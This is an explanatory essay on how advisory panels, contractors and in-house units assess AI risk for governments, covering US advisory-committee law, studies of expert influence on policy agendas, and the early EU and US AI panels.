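# Government advisory panels and consultancies that assess AI risk, and how they shape policy agendas

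## What a government AI risk assessment is and who writes it

Governments ask for written judgements of how dangerous artificial intelligence is, much as they do for chemicals, reactors and medicines. A risk assessment is a judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Deciding what to do about the risk is a separate step. Since 2023 many of these assessments have dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, and an assessment of it goes out of date just as quickly.

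The policy agenda is the set of problems to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. It is much shorter than the list of problems they know about, because they can attend to only a few at once. Policy alternatives are the remedies they seriously consider once a problem is on the agenda. A report on AI and cyberattack might put cyberattack on the agenda. If it also proposes licences for large models, it might add licensing to the alternatives, even for a minister who was already worried about cyberattack. The report coming out before the policy is not enough to establish either effect. Telling influence from coincidence requires process tracing, which means checking sequence, wording, testimony and rival explanations.

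### Assessing a risk and managing it

The usual distinction between assessing a risk scientifically and deciding what to do about it comes from American disputes about chemicals. By the early 1980s critics had challenged federal decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos, and some of them wanted regulators to stop doing the science entirely. Congress ordered a study, and the Food and Drug Administration paid for it under contract. A committee that included academics, consultants, an industry employee and a trade-union official worked on it from October 1981 to January 1983. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, published the study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

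The committee split regulation into two elements. Risk assessment was "the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure" to something hazardous. Risk management was the weighing of options and the choice of an action, and there engineering, cost and politics properly came in. An assessment would contain some or all of four steps:

- hazard identification: does the substance cause the harm at all?
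- dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the amount of exposure?
- exposure assessment: how much exposure do people have, before or after controls?
- risk characterisation: how large is the risk to people, and how uncertain is the estimate?

At each step, the assessor has to infer what the data don't show. Suppose a chemical harms people at high doses and nobody has measured its effects at low ones. The assessor must choose a mathematical curve to estimate the low-dose risk, and a more cautious curve gives a higher estimate from the same data. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" because they mix scientific judgement with policy, even though assessors make them within the assessment. It wanted assessors to state in writing which inference they had chosen and why, and it wanted federal agencies to share one set of guidelines. D. Warner North,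 a committee member, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee also advised agencies to publish the written assessment before making the regulatory decision and to have outside scientists review it.

The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between the two activities but opposed a separate assessing body, because it would respond more slowly to the regulators' needs and would not add to anyone's knowledge of the hazard. Its review of four regulatory agencies found no clear advantage for one structure over another. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) described practice at the time as still consistent with the committee's scheme. By then the 1983 report was known as the Red Book.

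AI assessors have inherited this vocabulary but have far less data. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant may fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model, which works in open-ended settings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reported no consensus on the state of the art. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and developers' commitments at the Seoul summit all call for assessments of frontier systems but largely leave the method open. Assessors' choices begin with which risks to cover. The paper itself covers catastrophic misuse and some loss-of-control risks but leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias. What the Red Book called risk assessment policy therefore makes up a larger share of any AI assessment, and more depends on who sets it. Scholars of co-production,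 the thesis that knowledge about a problem and the institutions that govern it form together, would expect this.

### Advisory panels and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Three kinds of author write these documents. An advisory panel is a group from outside government appointed to advise it. A contractor is a consultancy, think tank or testing firm that government pays to write an assessment or supply evidence for one. An in-house assessor is a government unit whose staff test models or assess risks. They differ in who appoints or pays them, who writes the remit (the written question or scope), who reads the drafts, what the public sees and who can stop the work.

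The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets most of the rules for American federal advisory panels. It covers any committee, board, panel or similar group that a statute creates, or that the President or an agency "establishes" or "utilizes", to get advice. The current regulations are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025). Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, the agency head appoints the members, who serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them and often without pay.

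The remit is a charter that sets out the committee's objectives, scope, duties, expected cost and number of meetings, and names the official who will receive the advice. The committee may not meet until an agency official has filed the charter with Congress and the Library of Congress, among others. An agency head who wants a new optional committee must also certify in writing that it is essential and that the information is not available elsewhere in government. The agency therefore writes the remit, but if Congress or the President ordered the committee, the charter has to follow their wording.

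An advisory committee's membership must be balanced in "the points of view represented and the functions to be performed", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Agencies achieve this balance in different ways. Under the statutory text in the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice. The Act itself contains no requirements on members' conflicts of interest, meaning financial or institutional stakes in the outcome, according to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. Other federal law covers members who count as special government employees, but the position differs for members who represent an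 interest.

Openness is the strongest part of the regime. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures*, meetings are open to the public unless the President or the agency head gives written reasons for closing one. Anyone may file a statement and, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, inspect minutes, working papers and drafts, so in principle a critic can read a draft before it is final. A federal officer must attend every meeting and can adjourn it. For most committees, that officer also approves the agenda.

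These rules generally don't cover a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so a small drafting group can do much of the writing in private as long as the parent committee deliberates on it afterwards. They also don't cover meetings at which experts give individual rather than collective advice.

A committee expires after two years unless its statute provides otherwise or the President or agency head renews it. Either official can usually end an optional committee sooner. Within a year of a Presidential committee's public report, Congress must receive an account of what happened to the recommendations. This account is useful for tracing the committee's influence, but the rules do not require one for an agency's ordinary committees.

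Panels are cheap and quick to set up, which suits a fast-moving subject. According to von Knebel in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, their weaknesses are politicised appointments, opaque selection, too many members from industry, and advice that officials are free to ignore. FACA bears on the first three but does nothing to stop officials from ignoring the advice.

### Contractors, and why most fall outside the Act

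For a contractor, the contract serves the same purpose as a committee's charter. The agency writes the statement of work, pays the fee and specifies what it wants delivered. A firm whose own employees write a report is not a committee, so the Act does not apply to it. The Act is harder to apply when a firm convenes outside experts on an agency's behalf, and a leading ruling on that situation concerns a risk assessment.

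In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafted an update of its work on benzene and cancer, and paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, a fixed sum to run a peer review. The EPA sent the firm 24 names, and the firm chose four of them and added two from its own database. The EPA set the questions, had final approval over the members and could comment on the draft report. Daniel Byrd, a consulting toxicologist, asked three times for the panellists' preparatory notes and got them only months after the meeting, through a freedom-of-information request. He sued, arguing that the panel was in effect an advisory committee.

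He lost on that point in the D.C. Circuit's *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999). The majority held that an agency "establishes" a panel only if it forms the panel itself, and "utilizes" one only if it actually manages or controls it, not if it merely influences it. The contract let the EPA veto members, but the majority considered what the agency had done, and it had never used the veto. Judge Williams, dissenting on this issue, thought the veto decisive whether or not the agency used it. He argued that a contractor will choose members with the veto in mind, just as presidents consider senators' opinions when they nominate judges.

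The dissent seems more realistic about how a firm treats a client, but the majority's test is the law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gave a contractor as an example of a body whose committees fall outside the Act if the executive branch does not actually manage or control them. The 2025 edition drops the example but keeps the test. Bartman (2000), in *Byrd v. EPA*, complained that agencies forming panels through contractors are now essentially exempt from the Act. He had been Byrd's lawyer, so he was not neutral, but his description of the incentive is fair. The benzene panel did meet in public, after a notice in the Federal Register, but the ruling removed the duty to do so.

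A firm that assesses AI for a federal agency therefore works under the terms of its contract. The agency normally sees drafts, but the public does not. Publication depends on the contract and the agency's willingness, though the public can file freedom-of-information requests for unpublished work. The agency can end the work by ending the contract or letting it lapse. Committees of the National Academies fall under separate rules, which allow an agency to use their advice only if no federal body managed or controlled the committee.

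### In-house assessors and British practice

Ministers or agency heads set an in-house assessor's remit and budget, without a charter or contract. The government pays its staff, and its drafts circulate among officials. A company that provides a model for testing may see the results early if the access agreement allows it. FACA does not apply to a group made up wholly of full-time federal employees, and such a unit has no equivalent duty to publish its working papers. The advantage for the government is that the staff can run tests themselves and repeat them on the next model. Whoever created the unit can usually rename it, merge it or give it a new mission, unless a statute protects it.

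Britain has no general statute corresponding to FACA. Its advisory bodies rely mainly on terms of reference and a code of practice for scientific committees, though a few have Acts of their own. *Government and academia*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes a system that changes constantly. The AI Council, an expert panel set up in 2019, stopped meeting in 2023 when its department moved to more ad hoc advice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, launched in 2018 with hopes of a statutory footing, was renamed in 2024 and absorbed into its parent department and the Government Digital Service in 2025.

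Several departments now keep a "college of experts", a standing list of specialists whom officials can consult. Members of the science and technology department's college are unpaid and typically work up to five days a year, while the transport department has offered academics £300 a day. An official who can choose which specialist to call has more influence over the advice than one who must consult a whole committee. The Institute for Government wants clear rules on whom a standing body advises, how it records disagreement and how its recommendations are tracked. The charters and minutes required by FACA cover some of these points for American panels.

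### One test result, two reports

In a hypothetical case, a government wants to know whether a new model makes cyberattacks easier. Testers switch off its safety filters, give it ordinary hacking tools and let it try 50 times to break into a simulated company network. It succeeds nine times. Its predecessor succeeded twice in 50 attempts, and a widely available attack program with no AI in it succeeded eight times.

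Scope comes first because it determines how prominently to report the nine successes. They are the main finding if the remit covers what an attacker could do after getting round the filters, but they belong in an annex if it covers the product as customers receive it, because nobody can buy the configuration tested.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The new model succeeds four and a half times as often as its predecessor, but only one more time in 50 than the attack program, which is a negligible gain.

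The authors then have to decide how much evidence they require. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, two equally good models would produce a gap as wide as nine against two by chance about 5.1 per cent of the time. Many scientists accept a difference as real only if that figure is below 5 per cent. A panel that follows this convention would report no statistically significant change, even though the new model is probably better at this task. With only fifty attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 31 per cent.

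The wording of the summary can widen the gap. One report opens, "The rate of successful break-ins has more than quadrupled in a single model generation." Another opens, "In a simulated network the model performed about as well as existing software, and its improvement on the previous version was not statistically significant." A minister would probably want a meeting after reading only the first, but not after reading only the second. Both statements are accurate, and both might pass for credible in the sense of technically sound, though critics could dispute their relevance to the decision or the fairness of the process. Neither recommends anything, so neither counts as risk management under the Red Book's definition.

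Different people control these choices under the three arrangements, although whoever writes the remit sets the scope in all of them. A FACA panel has to deliberate on its baseline in public, where a company or a critic can object. A contractor's client may read the summary in draft and suggest a milder or stronger verb. An in-house team picks the test and may be the only party with the raw logs. The Red Book's remedy would help here, because a reader who has all three counts and the reason for the chosen baseline can work out the other report.

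### The bodies and their dates

Since 2018 governments and international organisations have used all three kinds of author on AI.

| Body | Dates | Type of author |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | 2018–2021 | Advisory panel |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2018–2020 | Advisory panel |
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018–2025 (renamed 2024) | Advisory panel, later in-house |
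| UK AI Council | 2019–2023 | Advisory panel |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | First members 2022 | Advisory panel |
| Gladstone AI, for the US State Department | 2022–2024 | Contractor |
| UK AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until 2025) | From 2023 | In-house assessor |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US AI Safety Institute until 2025) | From 2023 | In-house assessor |
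| International AI Safety Report | From 2023 | Advisory panel |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | 2024–2025 | Advisory panel |
| Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models | 2024–2025 | Advisory panel |
| Chairs of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2024–2025 | Advisory panel |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | From 2025 | Advisory panel |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | From 2025 | Advisory panel |

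## Before AI: how studies explained the influence of expert advisers and consultants

Scholars studied expert advice to governments for decades before these AI bodies existed. Most of their cases concern health, pollution, climate and immigration, where the outcomes are known and transcripts are often public. Political scientists mainly wanted to know why officials take up one subject and neglect another, while sociologists of science were more interested in how a contested finding becomes the official view.

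### How a subject reaches the agenda

The standard account of policy agendas is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He wrote 23 case studies and conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people who worked on federal health or transport policy, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, consultants and academics. He returned over the four years to ask which problems occupied them and why, which let him track how their attention shifted.

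He rarely found officials identifying a problem and then looking for a solution. His model was the "garbage can", which Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, traces to research on universities. In that picture an organisation contains a loose mixture of problems, solutions and people, and its decisions depend on which of them happen to meet. Kingdon's version has three streams:

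- problems: conditions that officials have come to think they should act on, often because of a disaster or a worsening statistic
- policies: proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise for years, and that last longer if they look feasible, affordable and acceptable
- politics: elections, changes of administration, the national mood and organised pressure

The streams run largely independently. A proposal has its best chance when they converge in a "policy window". According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a window may open because of an outside crisis or because of "policy entrepreneurs". Policy entrepreneurs keep a favoured proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem is current. Windows are brief, and a proposal that isn't ready usually has to wait for another.

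In one of Kingdon's cases, the Nixon administration was worried in 1970 about the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and wanted a health initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician who ran a policy group in Minneapolis, suggested prepaid group practices. Patients pay such a practice a fixed fee, so its doctors earn nothing extra by treating them more. The practices had existed for decades, but Ellwood gave them a new name, "health maintenance organisations". The administration took up the idea, and Congress passed an act supporting it in 1973. Health costs were already on the agenda, and Ellwood supplied an alternative when officials were looking for one.

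Kingdon also coded how often his respondents treated each kind of participant as important. Interest groups were important in 84 per cent of interviews; academics, researchers and consultants in 66 per cent; and the mass media in 26 per cent. Researchers and consultants therefore ranked second among participants outside government. According to a summary by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, they affected policy alternatives more than agendas, and long-term directions more than short-term outcomes. Interest groups more often blocked proposals than promoted new ones.

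These percentages record what insiders believed about two policy fields in one country in the 1970s. Kingdon counted consultants together with academics, so the percentages can't show whether a firm working to a client's specification has more or less influence than a professor. Even so, they are a reason to look for an AI assessment's effect first in the remedies that officials considered.

Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, studied experts as organised groups. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in their field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. A profession whose members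 disagree about causes or remedies doesn't qualify.

Haas argued that such a community gains influence when officials are uncertain. Leaders facing an unfamiliar problem may not know which policy serves their own interests, so they turn to specialists, often after a crisis. The specialists explain causes and effects, frame the issue and propose policies. If members then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas reported that his contributors disagreed about why leaders defer to experts. Some assumed that officials look for credible technical advice, and others that officials accept only advice that helps them pursue goals they already have.

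The contributors described each community's members, their beliefs and their actions. They compared the same policymakers over time, and countries with an active community against countries without one. They also acknowledged limits to experts' influence. In John Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement, experts could agree only on matters outside the main political fights, and Haas accepted that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow experts' preferences. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. This later research therefore offers few of the comparisons that made the original design persuasive.

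In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) used Kingdon's streams model to classify expert groups, placing epistemic communities in the problem stream and "instrument constituencies", groups attached to a particular policy tool, in the policy stream. Some organisations belong in both. For example, a testing firm that reports a danger and recommends compulsory testing is defining a problem and promoting its own service as the solution.

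### Regulators and their scientific panels

Kingdon and Haas mostly begin with experts who already have something to tell officials. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied how expert findings come about. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) examines the scientific committees that advise the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to her later summary in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, the book's key insight was that advisers and officials draw the boundary between science and policy while the advice is being given, rather than in advance.

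Part of the reason is the kind of science regulators use, which Jasanoff (1993) contrasted with university research in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*. Regulators work to statutory deadlines, often from unpublished studies, and answer to Congress and the courts. Their methods are less settled and much more money depends on the result, so opponents have strong reasons to attack the assumptions behind it.

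Her case of Alar shows how a panel can influence the decision about how much evidence is enough. Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers used on apples. The EPA's pesticides office reviewed the animal tests, concluded that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and wanted it off the market promptly. The agency then had to submit its assessment to an outside Scientific Advisory Panel, which judged that all the animal studies were flawed and that the office should not have used them to calculate a risk.

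The EPA felt it could now only ask the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more tests. Environmental groups sued to force a decision on the existing evidence, but lost on procedural grounds. Uniroyal's own tests then appeared to confirm that the chemical caused cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published a separate risk assessment that relied partly on studies the panel had rejected. The assessment alarmed consumers, and Uniroyal withdrew the product.

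Alar was on the EPA's agenda before the panel met and stayed there afterwards. The panel removed the option of an immediate ban by ruling on the quality of the evidence. Many environmentalists concluded that industry had captured the panel. Jasanoff thought the panel had accepted the views of Uniroyal's experts with too little apparent regard for the EPA's contrary analysis.

Jasanoff compared this with two EPA reviews of the air-quality standard for ozone. In the late 1970s the agency's advisers criticized its data and arguments. The agency turned to a more sympathetic panel, claimed that some disputed points were policy questions outside the advisers' jurisdiction, and ended up in court. In the next review the EPA consulted its committee at least twice and let members discuss what counted as an "adverse health effect". This time the committee backed the agency's approach. Jasanoff concluded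 that negotiation produces more usable advice than a court-like hearing. The evidence is suggestive, but as she noted, the EPA had also substantially improved its methods between the reviews. The committee might have supported the better analysis under either procedure.

Other EPA advisers helped reorder the agency's priorities, as Jasanoff recounted in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (1992). In the late 1980s, 75 senior staff ranked 31 environmental problems, often with little data. William Reilly, who took over the agency in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to check the ranking and offer its own if it disagreed. The board set up a committee of 45 experts, most of them scientists. One subcommittee sorted ecological problems into high, medium and low risk, while another only listed areas where health risks might be relatively high.

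The committee's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), stated that values would always influence such rankings, and should. The chairs told Reilly that the work was more policy-oriented than usual. Many readers still took the report for a scientific re-evaluation of the EPA's priorities, and the journal *Science* titled its article "Counting on Science at EPA". EPA staff had already produced their own ranking, so much of what the outside experts added was authority.

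Writing down assumptions, as the National Research Council recommended in 1983, didn't end such disputes. In 1972 the EPA set out seven principles for identifying carcinogens. It had 17 when it dealt with the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane in 1975, and in 1985 a White House office listed 31. Each explanation gave the chemical industry, the White House budget office and other critics something new to contest. Disclosure is still justified, because the assumptions exist whether or not an agency states them, but an agency that does so should expect longer arguments.

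### Climate scenarios and the objection to co-production

Jasanoff developed the wider argument, co-production, in *States of Knowledge* (2004), a collection of essays she edited. The book focuses on how identities, institutions, discourses and representations take shape together. A representation might be a map, a risk ranking or a computer model of the future.

Beck and Mahony's *The politics of anticipation* (2018) examines models of the future in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. It concerns negative emissions, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. The main method in the models was to grow crops, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and bury it underground. Very little of this was happening when the models began to rely on it.

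The process began with a political target, a limit of 2°C of warming, which the European Union had favoured since 1996 and governments adopted in the UN climate talks in 2010. Modelling groups looked for pathways that would meet the limit even though emissions were still rising. Their models typically search for the cheapest combination of measures over a century, and they discount future costs, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now.

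Discounting makes late removal look cheap. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $50, and that removing a tonne in sixty years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the model divides the $200 by 1.05^60, or about 18.7. The future removal then counts as less than $11, so the model's cheapest plan is to emit now and remove later. At 1 per cent, the removal would count as about $110, and the cheapest plan would be to avoid the emission today.

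The IPCC collected many such pathways for its 2014 assessment. *Betting on Negative Emissions* (Fuss et al., 2014) found that 101 of the 116 pathways consistent with the 2°C limit relied on negative emissions. In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of the century. Many people read the scenarios as proof that only political will was lacking, but *The Politics and Governance of Negative Emissions Technologies* (Reynolds, 2018) pointed out that far fewer knew how much removal the scenarios assumed.

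Beck and Mahony conclude that scenarios have a "world-making" power, "potentially shaping the world in their own image". The IPCC's rule is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and negative emissions did not need its recommendation to become an option. Modellers included the technology in their pathways, which made the climate target look attainable, so governments that wanted to meet the target had a reason to plan for the technology. Critics, including the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, objected that promising to remove carbon later could excuse weak emissions cuts now.

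Governments would probably have considered negative emissions eventually, even without the scenarios. Researchers had proposed the technology by 2001, before it dominated the models, and a world that has emitted too much to meet a temperature limit can return to that limit only by removing some of the excess. The scenarios more plausibly explain the timing, and why burning crops received so much more attention than other methods or a faster fall in energy use.

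One objection to co-production is that no result could count against it. If governments plan for a technology that appears in the models, a scholar can say that knowledge shaped politics, and if they ignore it, the scholar can say that politics resisted knowledge. Because knowledge and politics influence each other, it is also hard to say how much of an outcome any one assessment caused.

Jasanoff answers in *States of Knowledge* that co-production is an idiom for interpreting complicated events, not a theory that predicts them. This concedes a good deal, since researchers can't use an interpretation that fits every case to identify the cases in which advice mattered. A better defence is to break the thesis into smaller, testable claims. For example, the claim about the IPCC scenarios would be wrong if governments had been planning large-scale carbon removal before modellers relied on it.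 Researchers can use co-production to choose which model assumptions and definitions to examine, including those that other methods treat as background, and then use ordinary historical evidence to determine whether they had an effect.

### Credibility and the uses of advice

Experts who write an assessment also need readers to accept them as scientists. In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called the effort to secure this acceptance "boundary-work". One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall praised science as practical and empirical when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn argued that people define the boundaries of science to suit the rival they face.

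Regulators also describe the same judgement as policy or as science, depending on who might challenge it. When the manufacturer of heptachlor and chlordane asked the EPA to send its cancer principles to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy, which protected them from outside scientists. In the hearings on the same pesticides, according to Jasanoff, it asked the judge to accept the principles as facts, which protected them from the company's lawyers.

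Stephen Hilgartner's *Science on Stage* (2000) uses three National Academy of Sciences projects on diet to explain how panels keep up an appearance of unity. It compares expert advice to theatre, with the published report as the performance and the drafts, quarrels and bargaining kept backstage. The Academy's 1982 report on diet and cancer kept its authority despite fierce criticism. Its 1980 report on healthy diets lost much of its standing after critics publicised members' ties to the food industry. In 1985 the Academy declined to publish a third report, on recommended nutrient intakes, after its authors and reviewers failed to agree. Because some of the worst disagreements end without a report, a reader who sees only finished reports will overestimate how much experts agree.

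Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, offered a more practical test of whether advice will be used. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that their work drew on more than 30 case studies and found that effective advice depends on three linked qualities. These are credibility (scientific soundness), salience (relevance to what the user has to decide) and legitimacy (people's acceptance of the information and the process behind it as fair). Researchers have since applied much the same tests to other bodies, as in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.

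Improving one quality of an advisory panel can damage another. A panel that includes company engineers may better understand the technology and what the companies can actually do than one that excludes them, but it may also look less fair. In the Alar case, the official panel applied stricter scientific standards than the environmental group did, yet the public gave more weight to the group, which seemed more disinterested.

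Officials may also want advice for reasons unrelated to its content. Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) compared immigration research at the British Home Office, the German federal migration office and the European Commission. She distinguished three ways officials may use such research: to decide what to do, to legitimise their organisation's general authority by showing that it consults experts, or to support a position they have already taken in a dispute, which she called substantiating.

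Each use of expertise leaves different evidence. An official who needs an answer asks an open question, wants the result before the decision and reads the detail. One who wants legitimacy cares more about publicity and the experts' reputation than about their findings. One who wants support for a position tends to commission work on a contested point and quote the parts that help. The EPA seems to have used expertise for this last purpose, substantiation, in 1981, when it defended its decision not to regulate formaldehyde by citing a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff.

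Officials can get the same result by choosing the right advisers instead of interfering in a report. They tend to pick advisers whose political views resemble their own, according to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019), and presidents routinely chose science advisers this way. Shared views make communication easier and unwelcome advice less likely. Sometimes rival factions inside a government each appoint their own experts, which restores some balance.

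### What consultants add and what they cost

These problems are more acute with consultants because the client pays them and may hire them again. Christopher Hood and Michael Jackson used the word "consultocracy" in *Administrative Argument* (1991) for a system in which consultants gain power over how government organises itself. The book catalogues 99 doctrines about good administration, such as the belief that competition improves a service. Hood and Jackson argued that such doctrines usually win acceptance through persuasive presentation rather than proof. If they are right, a firm that presents well has an advantage whatever the merits of its proposal.

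Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington extended the criticism in *The Big Con* (2023). They describe a cycle in which a government hires a firm for work that its own staff could have learned to do. The staff don't learn it, so they are less able to judge the firm's performance and more likely to need it again. The firm may also be advising companies that the government regulates. Mazzucato and Collington recommend rebuilding expertise inside government, requiring consultants by contract to share what they know, and making firms disclose their other clients. Their evidence is mostly case histories, and failures are easier to find than successes, so the book can't establish how often the cycle occurs.

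In *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (2019), Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues compared 120 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years. Each trust spent an average of about £1.2 million a year on management consultants. Higher spending was followed by lower efficiency, although the average loss was small.

Struggling hospitals are more likely to call in consultants, and statistical analysis can only partly correct for that. The study also measured hospital efficiency, so it can't show whether consultants changed which issues ministers considered. It is still evidence against the assumption that buying expert advice improves a public body's performance.

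Departments can still have good reasons to hire consultants. A department may need a rare skill for only six months. Recruiting staff can take longer than the decision allows, and civil servants may find it hard to tell their superiors that a favoured programme is failing. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, accepted in 2016 that consultants can be an important source of specialist skills when departments use them well.

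Contracting can also produce a good risk assessment. After doctors reported severe allergic reactions to sulfites, which restaurants used to stop food discolouring, the FDA contracted with a federation of biology societies to review the danger. The federation appointed a panel, and almost all its members had advised the FDA on the subject before. According to Jasanoff, the panel's draft recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, the panel instead advised the FDA to ban sulfites on some foods, especially fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA did so and met no serious opposition.

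The choice of members could easily have produced a report that nobody trusted, but the FDA's contractor showed its draft to people who disagreed with one another before the recommendation was final. Many of the consultancy contracts that worry Mazzucato and Collington include no such review.

### Four questions for tracing influence

Even when a report is well documented, its influence is hard to establish. Research on policy experiments separates concrete use, in which a finding directly affects a decision, from officials' slow absorption of ideas. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* acknowledges that a direct effect is difficult to demonstrate because so many things bear on a decision. Researchers who use process tracing address this problem by working out what evidence should exist if the report mattered, then looking for it. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen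 Van Evera distinguished two useful tests for such evidence. A claim must pass a "hoop" test to survive, though passing proves little. Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports the claim, but failing to find one doesn't refute it.

*Was the issue already on the agenda?* This is a hoop test. If ministers were making speeches, holding hearings or drafting bills about a danger before the assessment began, the assessment did not put it on the agenda. The commission itself suggests that the issue was already there, since a government that pays for a report on a subject is usually already interested in it. A report may still move one danger above another, as the EPA's ranking exercise was meant to do, or add a remedy, as Ellwood did.

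When official text reuses a distinctive phrase, number or category from an assessment, that can be nearly conclusive evidence of influence. "Health maintenance organisation" was Ellwood's own term, so its appearance in an act of Congress is evidence of his influence, whereas a common word such as "safety" could have come from anyone. Researchers also need to check who borrowed from whom, because officials may have put the phrase into the assessment's remit themselves, or both texts may have taken it from a third.

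One sign of a report's influence is that officials acknowledge it in hearings, memoirs or interviews. Boswell's work gives reason for caution, because officials risk little by praising experts, and the praise may lend authority to a decision they made for other reasons. Experts also have a motive to exaggerate their influence. Private notes from the time and testimony from an opponent are better evidence than later praise. If officials don't mention a report, that proves little, since people often forget where they first met an idea.

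An accident, an election, a lobbying campaign or another government's law may explain a policy that seems to have come from an expert assessment. It helps to compare a similar government that had no assessment, as Haas's contributors did with their expert communities. The details of timing matter too. The EPA found Alar dangerous, but the agency's own panel blocked its assessment, and the manufacturer later withdrew the product because an outside group had alarmed consumers. Someone who knew only about the EPA's finding and the withdrawal would naturally credit the assessment.

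## 2018 to 2023: the first AI commissions and committees

The European Commission and the US Congress each created an AI advisory panel in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. The United States added a standing committee in 2022. Companies that build or sell AI had seats on all three.

### Europe's expert group and its "red lines"

The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. Its 52 members included employees of Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Airbus, officials of industry associations, and many academics. Fewer members came from civil society groups, which included the consumer federation BEUC, the European trade-union confederation and the digital-rights group Access Now. The industry share depends on whether one counts trade associations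 and applied-research institutes with the companies.

Outsiders had few ways to check members' interests. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused a request for the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. Access Now, one of the group's sharpest internal critics, also took money from technology companies.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy and accountability.

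That week Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the result in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He wrote that he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chairman, a former Nokia president, gently asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, along with others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published text uses the phrase "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted four ethicists in the group, but he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

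Ursula Pachl, who represented BEUC, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, as the member who had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger and others had also drafted a passage on the long-term danger of highly intelligent systems. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) confirmed that he had helped with some of Metzinger's drafting and that none of it reached the final version.

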